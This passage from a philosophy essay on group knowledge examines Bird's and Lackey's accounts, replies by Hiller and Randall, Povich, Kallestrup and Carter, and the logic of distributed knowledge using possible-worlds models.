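Hiller and Randall go further and argue that access is neither sufficient nor necessary for a group to know something. Their main example of access without knowledge comes from Lackey. One Chicago police officer knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. Another, who lives next door to the boy, knows that he was wearing a Frida Kahlo T-shirt that morning. A third has seen a seven-year-old in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man in a park in the next neighbourhood. Anyone who interviewed all three could work out that the child in the park was probably the missing boy, but nobody does. Hiller and Randall say that the police department does not know this, because it has no working system for combining such reports.

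In Hiller and Randall's next version, officers must send their reports to a computer, which matches them, turns on a light and prints the result. A clerk carries the printout to the mayor without reading it. Hiller and Randall say that the department now knows where the boy probably is, although no officer does, and that it would not know if the computer had broken down unnoticed. The comparison is good because the officers' minds are the same whether or not the computer works. It is less clear that an unread printout is already knowledge. The mayor learns something by reading it, but people also learn things from thermometers, which have no knowledge.

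Hiller and Randall imagine a Pi Society to show that access is not necessary. Each of its 1,000 members memorises a different stretch of 1,000 digits of pi, and a sheet of paper lists their names in the right order. Hiller and Randall say that the society knows the first million digits, although no member could ever hold them all in mind, and that it would lose this knowledge if someone destroyed the sheet. This example is weaker than the printout, because a member who needs the 600,000th digit can find the right name on the sheet and ask. The members therefore have access to every digit, though not to all of them at once, and Lackey's definition need not require more than that.

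Bird partly agrees with Hiller and Randall. Near the end of the 2010 paper, he wrote that social knowledge must be able to play a role in the group, for example in its decisions, and that access is the main way it comes to play that role. He therefore did not expect members to have direct access in every case, even in principle. Hiller and Randall note that Lackey acknowledged this in a footnote but kept access in her definition. Bird's considered view is therefore closer to Hiller and Randall's than to the one Lackey defined.

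If a group's organisation and purpose matter more than access, two groups with equally good archives can know different things. Hiller and Randall compare Dr N.'s article with a clue in an old police record. Detectives can look at the record, but the department uses its archive only when a case requires it and does not expect to add to its knowledge by searching old files. Hiller and Randall conclude that the scientific community knows what is in the article, but the police department does not know the clue.

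They also accept that if a chess club and a basketball team have exactly the same members, the club may know a chess opening that the team does not, although every player on the team knows it. This fits how people assess organisations by their particular jobs. But it also means that a group could lose knowledge by narrowing its purpose, even if its members and records stayed the same.

### Popper's knowledge without a knower

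Karl Popper had already argued in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that theories, problems and arguments are knowledge in an objective sense, whether or not anyone believes them. One of his examples is a set of logarithm tables that a computer calculates and prints. Popper thought each figure was objective knowledge, even if no one ever reads it, and on his view a forgotten library book clearly counts too.

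Like Popper, Bird allows for knowledge that nobody has in mind, but Popper called it knowledge "without a knowing subject", whereas for Bird the community is the subject. Once Dr Q. has written down her theory, it belongs to Popper's objective knowledge, even if her notes stay in a drawer, but for Bird the notes add nothing to what the community knows, because they play no part in its work. If everyone died and the libraries remained, Popper's objective knowledge would survive in the books, but there would be no community left to know anything in Bird's sense.

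Bird and Popper also disagree about truth. Popper thought all scientific theories are conjectures, and he counted even false ones as objective knowledge. Bird requires knowledge to be true, so a refuted theory in an old journal is part of the scientific record but not part of scientific knowledge.

### Whether the analogy with belief holds

In *Knowing Science*, Bird uses the analogy between a person and a community to argue that science aims at knowledge. He starts from the function of belief in an individual and argues that science has a corresponding function. Ross objects that this treats belief as a natural feature of human psychology. Ross sides with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sees belief as a social construct. On Dennett's view, people describe one another as having beliefs because it is useful. The uses vary between cultures and over time, so belief may have no fixed function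 for science to share. Bird thinks his argument can allow for Dennett's view, but Ross doubts this. Another review, *Functioning but aimless science* (2024), also criticises Bird's account of the aims of belief and of science.

Ross nevertheless agrees with Bird that science accumulates knowledge and that this knowledge does not reduce to what individual scientists know. He finds Bird's historical examples and description of scientific institutions more convincing than the analogy. Ross even wonders whether individual scientists have scientific knowledge at all, or only use and look after science's knowledge. That doubt goes too far, because a chemist who understands a result and the evidence for it knows it as well as anyone knows anything, regardless of what the journals contain.

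Hiller and Randall find a different fault in the analogy. A person has to handle many kinds of questions and situations, while most groups are set up for a few purposes. A group may therefore be able to use its knowledge only in certain ways. You couldn't reliably find out whether the department's computer has matched the reports by asking the officers in the corridor where the missing boy is. This helps explain how a group could know something yet sometimes fail to use it. But it also makes the group less like a person, and that likeness was Bird's reason for saying that groups know things.

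They suggest that a group might not need beliefs in order to know. Most mousetraps have a spring, but a device without one is still a mousetrap if it catches mice. Similarly, a person might need beliefs in order to know, while a group might need only something that does the same job. Bird (2024) also defends a functional account of group knowledge in *Naturalized knowledge-first and the epistemology of groups*. The comparison works only if knowledge, like a mousetrap, is defined by the job it does. Someone who thinks that knowing involves understanding will not accept a substitute for belief that merely stores a statement and passes it on.

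Automation sharpens this disagreement. Bird's book opens with sciences such as meteorology, in which machines collect and process much of the data. Birch (2023), in *Knowing Science, by Alexander Bird*, examines Bird's reasons for thinking that science might not need people, and argues against the idea that a group can know what none of its members knows. A network of instruments and computers could in principle produce true statements, check them and act on them, and so meet all three of Bird's conditions without anyone understanding any of the results. Requiring that members have access to the results would keep people involved, but Bird does not insist on this requirement, and Hiller and Randall reject it.

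## Lackey's objections to Bird and the replies

Bird's account allows a community to know Dr N.'s result even when no living person has heard of it. Lackey (2014), in *Socially extended knowledge*, objects that the community could not sensibly act on such knowledge. She also objects that Bird cannot explain how a community stops knowing something when its members come to believe the opposite.

### The argument from action

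Lackey relies on two principles. One is that if you know something, it is rational for you to act as if it is true. The other is that a group does something only if at least one of its members does something that helps to bring it about. As Povich sets out the argument, it applies to any result p that everyone has forgotten:

1. If a group knows p, it is rational for the group to act as if p.
2. A group acts only through its members.
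3. If no member is aware of p, the members cannot rationally act as if p on the group's behalf.
4. So it is not rational for the group to act as if p.
5. So the group does not know p.

Suppose Dr N. discovered that a certain enzyme helps cancer cells to develop. A panel of scientists who had never heard of the discovery could still approve a drug that works only if the enzyme has this effect. But they would have no good reason to approve it, and would just be lucky if it worked.

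Povich accepts both principles but thinks that "acting as if p" can mean two things. People act *on* what they know when their knowledge helps to produce the action, and merely *in accordance with* it when the action just happens to fit. For example, a witness who knows that a car was red might say "red" in court only because a coin came up heads. Answering this way is unreasonable, but she still knows that the car was red. So knowing p makes it rational to act on p, but it doesn't make every action that happens to fit p rational.

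The panel is like the witness with the coin, because Dr N.'s article played no part in its decision. Povich says that for the community to act on Dr N.'s result, the article would have to influence what the community decides. He describes how this could happen without anyone reading it. Scientists build a reliable system that checks old results for statistical significance, effect size and similar signs of quality. It passes Dr N.'s result to a second system, which the community also has good reason to trust, and the second system recommends developing a drug. A member of the community clicks "approve" without ever learning about the enzyme. Following Bird, Povich suggests that the Large Hadron Collider may be a real example of this kind of automation.

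This is a good answer to step 3. The member who clicks "approve" has reason to trust the recommendation, so she acts reasonably and can help the community act on a result she is unaware of. Lackey could reply that the click depends on what the member knows about the system, not on anyone's knowledge of the enzyme. That is true of the member, but the community developed this drug rather than another because of Dr N.'s result, so a full explanation of what the community did has to mention that result. This doesn't prove that the community knew the result, but it removes Lackey's reason for saying that the community could not know it.

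The original story has no such system, so the community can use the article only if someone reads it, and then a member is aware of the result. But people also have to recall most of what they know before they can act on it, and nobody concludes that they didn't know it before they recalled it.

### The UN Population Commission

Lackey gives an example adapted from one by the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen. The 47 members of the UN Population Commission collect data separately and enter them into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this finding to the *New York Times*, which reports it as the commission's. None of the members realises that the rate is rising. A defender of Bird could say that the commission knew this and acted on its knowledge by telling the newspaper.

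Lackey doubts that the commission did anything. Nobody calls it an action when a lift door opens automatically, and she sees no clear difference between the door and the message. Hiller and Randall answer that the commission is an agent and a lift door is not, though they admit that this is too quick. Not everything an agent does is an action, as a person's hiccups show. Even Povich suspects that the message is not a group action, because no member's act is part of sending it, so in his own example someone has to click "approve".

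Lackey then supposes that the commission has to vote on whether to increase funding for programmes for Latinos. The members have no reason to think the birth rate is rising, so they vote no. If the commission knew that the birth rate was rising, its knowledge would have had no influence on its vote.

Hiller and Randall reply that knowledge guides action only in a suitable setting. A person who knows an answer may still get it wrong if she has to give it instantly. They conclude that knowing p makes it rational to act as if p when the setting is right for using that knowledge. A vote based on what the commission's members have in their heads is the wrong setting, because the finding is in the computer. Hiller and Randall compare such a vote to trying to locate the Palau by surveying its crew. But if the captain knows the position, as Faulkner says, the comparison doesn't help them much, because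 the survey would succeed as long as it included the captain.

They also describe a case in which the finding does affect the vote. Before anyone has compiled the figures, the commission resolves to vote for the funding if the birth rate is rising and against it if the rate is falling. The computer compiles the figures, and an intern who has not seen them presses the button that casts the vote. The commission votes yes because the birth rate is rising, and everyone involved has acted sensibly.

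This shows that a group can arrange to respond to a fact its members don't know about, but such a response doesn't always require knowledge. If a family sets its thermostat to 18 degrees and goes to bed, the heating will come on when the house gets colder than that. We can explain this without saying that the family knew the temperature at three in the morning. Hiller and Randall say that they are only defending group knowledge against Lackey's objections, and for that purpose the commission's vote is enough.

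The clause about the setting also needs a limit, because almost any fact in a filing cabinet would guide a group's actions in some setting. Hiller and Randall require the group to have a working structure designed to handle that kind of information.

### When members come to believe the opposite

A defeater can be a belief that a person has or ought to have. Carter gives the example of someone who carelessly walks past several signs saying that the zoo is closed. This person no longer has good reason to believe that the zoo is open, however good the earlier evidence was.

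Lackey adds a defeater to the story of Dr N. Many scientists have never seen his article and so come to believe that the enzyme plays no part in cancer. They agree on this at conferences, teach it in lectures, plan experiments around it and approve drugs that depend on it. Bird has to say whether the community still knows Dr N.'s result.

If Bird says that the community doesn't know the result, Lackey objects that scientists disagree so often that communities would know much less than people suppose. She adds that it would be arbitrary for members' beliefs to destroy knowledge that those beliefs do nothing to support. If Bird says that the community still knows the result, it knows one thing while believing the opposite, which would be irrational in a person. He could avoid this by denying that a community's knowledge involves belief, but Lackey thinks he could no longer distinguish knowing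 something from being in a position to know it.

The charge of arbitrariness is the easiest to answer. Hiller and Randall point out that people's minds did support the knowledge, since Dr N. worked out the result and wrote the article. If the article had appeared out of nowhere, they say, the community would not know what was in it. Carter suggests that Lackey's complaint must be that no one's mind supports the knowledge when the defeater appears. But an individual's evidence can also lie in the past. A woman may know that a certain mushroom is edible long after forgetting how she learned it, and can lose this knowledge when she reads a convincing warning.

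Hiller and Randall accept that communities would know less, and they think this is true of science. Povich tries to avoid this consequence by arguing that Dr N.'s article defeats the widespread belief, not the other way round. He draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief can lose its justification if the believer had another reliable method available and would have reached a different belief by using it as well. Goldman included methods such as searching one's memory but excluded gathering new evidence. An individual scientist who read Dr N.'s article would be gathering new evidence, but for the community, Povich says, reading it is more like remembering, so the scientists' failure to look in their own journals undermines what they all believe.

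Misleading articles on the other side make this harder to maintain. Povich allows that the two bodies of work might then cancel each other out, leaving the community with no knowledge. He thinks any plausible account will have this result in a field full of conflicting evidence. He also offers a different reply, on which there are no defeaters, only a rule against believing what one doesn't know. On this view, the community breaks the rule by believing that the enzyme is harmless, but it still knows Dr N.'s result.

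It is hard to believe that a community knows something that its members deny in every lecture. Bird would do better to say that the community has lost the knowledge. He can say this and keep most of his view, because scientists' current beliefs can remove knowledge from a community even if not all of its knowledge comes from those beliefs. If a fire destroyed the last copy of the article before anyone had formed a view about the enzyme, the fire could still change what the community knew.

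Carter adds a practical doubt about the example, crediting it to Olle Blomberg. If whole conferences discuss the enzyme and the article is easy to find, someone should have found it. If nobody did, perhaps the article was not accessible in Bird's original sense, and the community had lost the result before anyone denied it.

### The same problem for joint commitment

Lackey directed her argument at Bird's radical view, but Carter argues that defeaters are just as troublesome for the moderate view that group belief is a joint commitment. The three creationists jointly accept that a pot dates from about 14,000 BC. For the committee to come to believe that the pot is a modern fake, at least one member has to act, for example by proposing it. Carter says that this breaks the member's commitment to act as if the pot is ancient, and that the committee then no longer has its original belief. The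 new belief therefore cannot defeat the original one, because the committee never holds both at once. Calling the committee's attitude "acceptance" instead of "belief" doesn't help, because the same argument applies.

Evidence that the committee ought to have noticed raises a related difficulty. People ought to follow their evidence whatever their goals are and whatever anyone else does. But on the joint-commitment view, members have to act on the group's position only as long as the others do too. Carter concludes that the joint-commitment view cannot explain why a member ought unconditionally to help the committee take account of the evidence.

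Carter concludes too quickly that a member who proposes a doubt breaks a commitment. Gilbert lets members express personal doubts, and a member who reports that the sample was contaminated seems to be doing what the committee is for. Carter's own solution makes such reports part of the commitment, because members agree to rely on a claim only as far as the group's evidence warrants and to update that evidence when they learn something new.

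In his example, a committee has to award scholarships of £100,000, £50,000 and £25,000 to three students. It rates the quality of its evidence at seven out of ten and ranks student A first and student B last. A member, Rebus, then discovers that B scored 36 on an admissions test, not 27, and corrects the committee's database. In another version, he records that the person who researched A was careless. In both versions, Rebus keeps his commitment and the committee loses its justification for the ranking. With this change, the moderate view can explain defeat. Bird could explain it similarly, since a scientific community also has procedures for correcting its record, such as retracting articles.

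### Knowing and being in a position to know

Lackey thinks that the scientific community is only in a position to know Dr N.'s result, just as she is in a position to know about her friend's crime while the letter of confession is still unopened on her desk. Povich objects that this comparison assumes what she needs to prove, because it treats the article as something the community has not yet taken in. He compares the article to a memory that a person has not called to mind. On his view, individual scientists are in a position to know the result, but the community already knows it.

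Povich's comparison also assumes what he needs to prove. Referees had read Dr N.'s article, so it is not like a sealed envelope. A closer comparison would be a letter that its owner opened, read, checked and filed ten years ago and has since completely forgotten. Most people would say that she used to know what was in it and could look it up, not that she knows it now.

Kallestrup supports Lackey by distinguishing a belief that someone holds but is not thinking about from a mere disposition to form one. If a car passes while you are deep in conversation, you may store the belief that it went by without ever consciously thinking it. By contrast, you don't yet believe a conclusion that you would accept only after weighing the reasons for it. Kallestrup says that knowledge requires a stored belief, and that the community has none about Dr N.'s result because the result is not in anyone's memory,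 or in anything that works closely enough with someone's memory to count as part of it.

In their reply to Kallestrup, Hiller and Randall say groups can store beliefs in different ways. A company may believe something because its directors do, a committee because its members have made a joint commitment, and a scientific community because it keeps journals and regularly searches them. They even think the police computer's unread printout is itself the department's knowledge of where the missing boy is. Kallestrup requires a stored belief to be effortless to retrieve, but Hiller and Randall require only that the group can recall the information or use it in at least some relevant actions. They also disagree about whether a journal can do for a community what memory does for a person, and comparisons with letters don't settle the question.

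Lackey has a more practical reason for insisting on the distinction. People often say that an organisation *should have known* something, as they would say of a person who had good reason to open an envelope but didn't. If access were enough for knowledge, a group that met Bird's other conditions would already know whatever its members could look up, and nobody could blame it for failing to find out. Hiller and Randall, who reject the access condition, can allow for such blame. They say that in Lackey's example of the three police officers, an auditor could fault the department for having no system to combine the officers' reports.

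### Lackey's own account

Lackey's alternative gives members' beliefs a necessary role without reducing a group's view to a count of them. As Koscholke quotes it, a group justifiably believes p if and only if two conditions hold:

1. A significant percentage of its operative members (a) justifiably believe p, and (b) have grounds for that belief which are coherent when someone adds them together.
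2. If the members disclosed all their evidence about p and discussed it rationally, as their duties as individuals and as a group require, this would not produce further evidence that, added to those grounds, left p insufficiently probable.

What counts as a significant percentage depends on the group. In a dictatorship it may be one person.

Lackey explains the need for coherent grounds with an example about 100 museum guards, all of whom have good reason to believe that one of the guards is planning a theft. Twenty think only Albert is planning one, another twenty think only Bernard is, and so on. Every guard is justified, but Lackey says the group is not, because the guards' reasons contradict one another. The disclosure condition covers another version, in which the guards believe that a man stole a painting. Their reasons are compatible, but for each reason some guard knows of evidence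 against it. If the guards shared this evidence, they would no longer have good reason for their belief.

Lackey has a similar account of group belief that doesn't require justification. A review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* describes this account as partly summative, because operative members must believe p, and partly about the group, because their grounds must fit together. One of her reasons for requiring members to believe p is that organisations lie. Suppose a tobacco company's directors all believe that smoking is dangerous but jointly agree to maintain that it is safe. On Gilbert's account, the company seems to believe what it tells the public, so it isn't lying, whereas on Lackey's account it is lying because it believes that smoking is dangerous.

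Lackey's account has trouble with groups whose members hide their beliefs from one another. Kallestrup discusses groups in which every member believes the same thing but is afraid to say so. None of them knows whether the others agree, so none can reasonably act on the belief in the group's name. This supports Gilbert's suggestion that a summative account should also require members to know that the others know. Lackey's account has no such requirement, so by her own principle that knowledge makes it rational to act, it attributes too much knowledge to groups.

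Kallestrup also imagines a Library Committee and a Squash Club with the same seven members, like the chess club and the basketball team. If the members know that the library is short of textbooks, it would be odd to say that the Squash Club knows it. Lackey accepts the odd result in a similar case. She thinks that if all the members of a philosophy department believe a certain supermarket has the best hummus in Chicago, the department believes it too, though this is too unimportant to mention.

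Shokri criticises Lackey's, Quinton's and Gilbert's accounts and proposes one that could avoid both difficulties. It says that a group believes p when a sufficient majority of its members believe "given some of the group's considerations, p", and also believe that the majority believe this. The three creationists can agree that, given the committee's laboratory method, the pot dates from 14,000 BC, so the committee believes this date although none of them does. But Shokri's account still depends on what members believe, so a community that has forgotten Dr N. doesn't believe his result.

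### The password as a counterexample

Koscholke uses the lemonade company's password to argue that Lackey requires too much. No employee has the correct belief about what the last character is, so no significant percentage of them justifiably holds that belief, and there are no grounds for it to add together. But if the employees disclosed everything they know, their combined information would imply what the last character is. They therefore meet Lackey's condition about disclosure but not her condition about members' beliefs. If they nevertheless know the password as a group, and knowledge requires justified belief, then a group can justifiably believe something that no member believes.

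The founder's instructions are complicated because, if she had simply told each employee one character, the last employee would know the last character, and Lackey could say that one person is a significant percentage of this group.

Koscholke gives two further reasons to think that the employees know the password. First, they could appropriately rely on it when they open the recipe, and people should rely only on what they know. Second, the founder would naturally say that she wants the whole group, and no smaller group, to know the password. But the employees can rely on the password only once they have worked it out, and by then at least one of them believes that the last character is such-and-such. The founder's remark may mean only that the employees have the password *between them*, which Lackey can accept.

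Koscholke also borrows Bird's example that in 1945 the Americans, British and Canadians knew how to build an atomic bomb, although the method was a closely guarded secret. He concludes that a group can know something that is not accessible, and so not accessed. But the people who built the bomb had accessed the relevant information, which was inaccessible only to outsiders, including most citizens of those countries.

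The password doesn't refute Lackey, because she can say that the employees are in a position to know it. An example by Paul Silva, which Koscholke mentions, is harder for her to answer. All the members of a company's board believe something, and each knows that the others do. Later, each member privately gives up the belief. Silva holds that the board still has a justified belief. If the members changed their minds for no good reason, their old evidence is as strong as before, and nobody has to work anything out for the board to go on acting as it did. Lackey has to say that the board stopped believing without anyone on it noticing.

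### Kallestrup's middle view

Kallestrup holds that a group's knowledge need not reduce to what its members know, but that facts about the members always determine it. He therefore treats the burning library as an objection to Bird. A fire could destroy Dr N.'s article without changing anything about the scientists, so, he argues, the community never knew what was in the article.

For smaller teams, however, he rejects Lackey's argument from action. In his example of the physicist and the mathematician, neither knows that parallel universes exist when the paper comes out. But each knows half of the proof and sends it to the assistant as planned, so the team's publication is no accident. This is a convincing general answer to step 3. Members can reasonably contribute to a group's action if they know how their part fits in, even if they don't know the conclusion the action depends on.

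Kallestrup's answer to the objection that the team is only in a position to know is less convincing. He says that the team has a stored belief in the conclusion, because the two researchers considered the conjecture carefully and could easily retrieve that belief together if they got in touch. But each would first have to learn that the other had succeeded, and by Kallestrup's own standard, a group that needs new information to reach a conclusion doesn't believe it yet.

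Povich's automated story also includes the planning that makes the team's action reasonable, since scientists built the system for a purpose and someone approved its recommendation. Kallestrup would therefore have to object that a machine did the combining. One could answer him by counting the computer as a member of the group, or by treating it as part of the members' minds, as some philosophers treat a notebook that a forgetful person relies on. Hiller and Randall doubt both suggestions, because a printout is hardly an agent and it is unclear whose mind the police computer would be part of.

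### Which objections survive

Lackey's argument from action fails against groups that have arranged to use information their members never see, because the people who carry out the arrangement can all act reasonably. Her point about what a group should have known succeeds only against the version of Bird's account in which access is enough for knowledge. Her argument from defeaters partly succeeds. Bird has to admit that what scientists now believe can make a community lose knowledge, and any other account of group knowledge has to explain how that happens too.

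The distinction between knowing and being in a position to know is the most serious problem for Bird's own example. Someone who sees Dr N.'s article as a well-kept record rather than a memory has been given no reason to change their mind. Bird would do better to rely on Hiller and Randall's police computer, which had already derived the conclusion about the missing boy and produced a printout for the mayor to act on.

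## What the members' information implies: distributed knowledge in logic

The lemonade company's employees could work out the password by combining what the founder told them, whether or not they already know it as a group. What members could work out this way is called distributed knowledge, and it has an exact definition in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge. We can use that definition to separate what the members' information supports from whatever else a group needs in order to know it.

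### Possible worlds

A possible world is one complete way the relevant facts could be. Baltag and Smets (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge*, use the example of a closed box that holds a penny and a quarter. Each coin shows heads or tails, so there are four possible worlds. Suppose both coins show heads. Someone has told Ann which side the penny shows and Bob which side the quarter shows, and Ann and Bob both know who was told about which coin. Let p be "the penny shows heads" and q be "the quarter shows heads".

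| World | p | q | Can Ann rule it out? | Can Bob rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | true | true | no | no |
| 2 | true | false | no | yes |
| 3 | false | true | yes | no |
| 4 | false | false | yes | yes |

Ann cannot tell two worlds apart if she would have the same information in both. For example, she cannot tell world 1 from world 2, because the penny shows heads in each. Logicians write this as 1 ~Ann 2. An agent knows a statement φ in a world s if and only if φ is true in every world the agent cannot tell apart from s. In either world, Ann therefore knows p, which is true in both, but she doesn't know whether q is true.

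In the model, an agent knows whatever is true in every world the agent can't rule out. Logicians usually assume that no agent can rule out the actual world, so whatever an agent knows is true. They often also assume that agents always know what they know and what they don't know. The model contains nothing that corresponds to belief or justification, the two requirements for knowledge that are hardest to apply to a group.

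### What everyone knows, common knowledge and distributed knowledge

A statement is distributed knowledge in a group if it is true in every world that no member can rule out. In symbols, s ~G t if and only if s ~i t for every member i, so the group's relation is the intersection of its members' relations. Ann rules out worlds 3 and 4, and Bob rules out worlds 2 and 4. Only world 1 is left, and "p and q" is true there. Ann and Bob therefore have distributed knowledge that both coins show heads, although neither of them knows it.

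Distributed knowledge is weaker than everyone in the group knowing something. Ann and Bob both know "p or q", Ann because she knows p and Bob because he knows q. Common knowledge is stronger still, because it requires that everyone knows the statement, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Gilbert's joint commitments depend on common knowledge of who has agreed to them. Ann and Bob don't have common knowledge of "p or q". Ann thinks the quarter may show tails, and in that case Bob would have no reason to think that either coin shows heads, so Ann doesn't know that Bob knows "p or q". They do have common knowledge that Ann knows whether the penny shows heads and that Bob knows whether the quarter does.

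The password works the same way as the coins. Each employee can rule out some passwords, and between them they rule out all but one, so they have distributed knowledge of it. This doesn't settle whether they know it in the ordinary sense, which is what Koscholke and Lackey disagree about.

A group never loses distributed knowledge by gaining a member, because a new member can only rule out more worlds. Real groups can lose knowledge this way, since a newcomer may bring misleading evidence. The model leaves out such defeaters because it contains only accurate information. If we treated the museum guards' suspicions as knowledge in the model, the guards would together rule out every world, including the actual one.

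### What changes when the members talk

Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) show in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* that a group can have distributed knowledge of something its members would not all know even after telling one another everything. Distributed knowledge therefore cannot be defined as what the members would know after such an exchange. For example, the statement "p, and Bob does not know p" is true in world 1, so it is distributed knowledge between Ann and Bob, and Ann even knows it by herself. But Bob can never know it, because he would have to know p, which would make the second half of the statement false.

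Neither of them can know a slightly different statement, before or after they talk: "Both coins show heads, and neither Ann nor Bob knows that they do." This statement is also true in world 1 and is therefore distributed knowledge. Before they talk, neither knows it because each has seen only one coin. After they compare notes, it is false, and they can learn only that it *was* true. In *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) describe distributed knowledge as backward-looking because it concerns what was true before anyone shared anything.

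An outsider could know the statement while it was still true. Suppose Ann and Bob each write to Carol without speaking to each other. Carol then knows that both coins show heads and that neither Ann nor Bob knows this. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, mention this reading, on which distributed knowledge is what a "wise man" would know if every member reported to him. The reading fits the definition well, but what an imaginary extra person would know is a poor reason for saying that the group knows it.

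Ågotnes and Wáng add an operator, R, for what is true after a group's members have shared all their information with each other. R φ is true for Ann and Bob if φ is true once we change the model so that each of them can rule out every world that either could rule out before. Other people's information about the coins stays the same. They know that Ann and Bob have shared their information but not what was said, as if they had watched the two go into a meeting room.

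With this operator, Ågotnes and Wáng can state exactly which distributed knowledge can become common knowledge:

R_G C_G φ ↔ D_G R_G φ

A statement will be common knowledge after the members share their information if and only if they already had distributed knowledge that it would be true afterwards. Distributed knowledge that both coins show heads can therefore become common knowledge, since sharing information does not change the coins. "Both coins show heads, and neither of us knows it" cannot, because sharing the information makes it false. Defining distributed knowledge as what the members would know after sharing their information thus works for ordinary facts, such as a ship's position or a password, and fails only for some statements about what the members themselves know.

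### What the members can put into words

The operator R presupposes that the members can somehow pass on all their information. Van der Hoek and colleagues doubt that group knowledge is useful if the members cannot make it explicit by communicating. They therefore propose a principle of full communication, under which, if the group knows φ, then φ should follow logically from the set of all statements that at least one member knows.

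Distributed knowledge doesn't always satisfy this principle. Roelofsen (2005), in *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics*, gives a counterexample with only four worlds, which we can illustrate with the coins. Suppose Ann and Bob speak a language with no words for heads, tails or either coin. They can say only whether the coins match, and who knows what about that. Neither knows whether the coins match. Anything Ann can truthfully say about her situation would also be true if the penny had shown tails. The statements they know therefore don't imply that the coins match. But their combined information leaves only world 1, where the coins match, so by the intersection definition they have distributed knowledge that the coins match.

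Roelofsen explains that the mismatch arises because an agent can have information it cannot express. Ann can rule out world 3, in which the penny shows tails and the quarter shows heads. But every statement she knows is also true in world 3, so nothing she says can help Bob rule it out.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the model meets two conditions:

- it has finitely many worlds;
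- for any two worlds, some statement is true in one and false in the other.

Under these conditions, the members can describe any set of worlds exactly, and each can tell the others which worlds to rule out. If Ann and Bob have their words for heads and tails again, Ann can say "p", Bob can say "q", and the conclusion follows. Van der Hoek and colleagues also show that the definitions can give different results when either condition fails. Roelofsen later found that the conditions are stricter than necessary, and described exactly the models in which the principle holds.

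Galimullin and Kuijer don't choose between the two definitions. They point out that people might share information without words, such as by pointing, and that machines might merge their databases. Which definition is more useful depends on how the group communicates. On the Palau, the sailors had words and numbers for everything they needed to report. In Ross's laboratory, a colleague may learn more by watching than from any statement.

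Galimullin and Kuijer also compare twelve ways to define distributed knowledge. The definitions differ in whether the members share statements or something richer, whether each contributes one statement or an endless list, whether they speak all at once or take turns, and whether one member or every member must learn the conclusion. Many of these choices make no difference, so the twelve definitions reduce to five.

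Taking turns makes no difference, for example, if each member contributes a single statement. Suppose Ann knows p, and Bob knows that if p is true then r is true. If Ann announces p first, Bob can then announce r. If they must speak at the same time, Bob can announce "if p, then r" instead, and both still learn r. The lemonade company's founder likewise gave her employees conditionals.

The differences appear when the lists are endless. Imagine that Ann and Bob each have an endless row of coins, all showing tails, and that both know a lamp is on if and only if the two rows match completely. Their language has a name for each coin but no word for "all". If each makes one statement, they can describe only finitely many coins, so they cannot establish that the lamp is on. They can establish it if each gives an endless list of statements. Real people make only finitely many statements, which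 they can join into one with "and". So there is only one definition to consider for a group of perfect reasoners who share what they know by talking.

### Logical omniscience

The model treats group members as perfect reasoners, though real ones are not. Everything that follows from an agent's premises is true in any world where those premises are true, so an agent who knows the premises also knows all their consequences, however long the proof. This idealisation is called logical omniscience, and Baltag and Smets assume it even for the weakest kind of knowledge they consider.

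Suppose that nine people each receive a few of the clues to a Sudoku puzzle. Together the clues fix every number in the grid, so the nine have distributed knowledge of the solution before anyone has spoken. If they read their clues aloud, then in the logical model each of them immediately knows the solution, but real people would still have to solve the puzzle. For distributed knowledge to become someone's actual knowledge, the members have to share their information and someone has to draw the conclusion. Experiments are needed to find out whether real groups manage to share their information.

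Van der Hoek and colleagues illustrate group knowledge with three computer scientists who are trying to prove a theorem. One has proved a lemma, another has proved a second lemma, and the third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the theorem. If they met at a conference, they could conclude that the theorem is true. The inference is so short that assuming logical omniscience distorts the example very little.

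But the example has a deeper problem, because a mathematical theorem could not have been false. If the model contains only worlds that are mathematically possible, the theorem is true in all of them, and each scientist already knows it. The example works only if we treat the theorem like "the penny shows heads" and include worlds in which it is false. In a related result, van der Hoek and colleagues themselves prove that if no particular facts are given, the group can be shown to know exactly the statements that each member can be shown to know.

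The model therefore works well for groups whose members hold different facts, but poorly when members do different parts of the reasoning. In an ordinary possible-worlds model, each of Hiller and Randall's mathematicians would know their theorem from the start, three years before they proved it.

Distributed knowledge is best understood as potential knowledge, which sometimes matters in itself. Dong (2024), in *Permissible Knowledge Pooling*, imagines a company that sells access to two servers. One links users to ID numbers, and the other links ID numbers to websites visited. In the example, European privacy law allows the company to sell a customer access to either server but not to both, because anyone with both could find out which websites each user visits. This risk exists before anybody combines the data, so assessing what an eavesdropper could learn requires working out what the servers'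 data imply together, not just what each server contains.

### Which collections count as groups

Dong treats the servers as agents, which suggests a way to apply the logic to the earlier cases. No living scientist has any information about Dr N.'s forgotten result, so the scientists alone don't have distributed knowledge of it. If the journal counts as a member of the community, however, the community has distributed knowledge of what the article reports. But Dr Q.'s drawer could count as a member too. The logic takes the list of members as given, so it cannot explain why Bird's community should include the journal and leave out the drawer.

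The logic also counts any set of people as a group. Ann and a stranger in another country have distributed knowledge of whatever their information jointly implies, even if they will never meet. Two groups with the same members, such as the Library Committee and the Squash Club, always have the same distributed knowledge. Distributed knowledge therefore supervenes on the members' information. This fits Kallestrup's claim that facts about individuals determine what a group knows, but he also requires the individuals to have common aims and assigned roles, and the logic does not.

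Because any set of agents counts as a group, logicians can compare what any two groups know. For Baltag and Smets, one group knows at least as much as another if it can rule out every world that the other can. Suppose that, in the original example, Charles has learned only whether the two coins match. Any two of Ann, Bob and Charles can then work out how both coins lie, but none of them can do so alone. Each pair therefore has the same distributed knowledge as every other pair, and more than any single person.

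In a variation, someone announces that the coins do not both show tails. Suppose the penny shows tails and the quarter heads. Ann sees the penny and can infer that the quarter shows heads. Bob still considers two outcomes possible, and so does Charles, who knows only that the coins differ. Ann knows strictly more than either of them. But Bob and Charles together know as much as she does, because only the actual outcome is compatible with their combined knowledge. An expert who knows more than each of her colleagues may therefore know no more than they do as a group.

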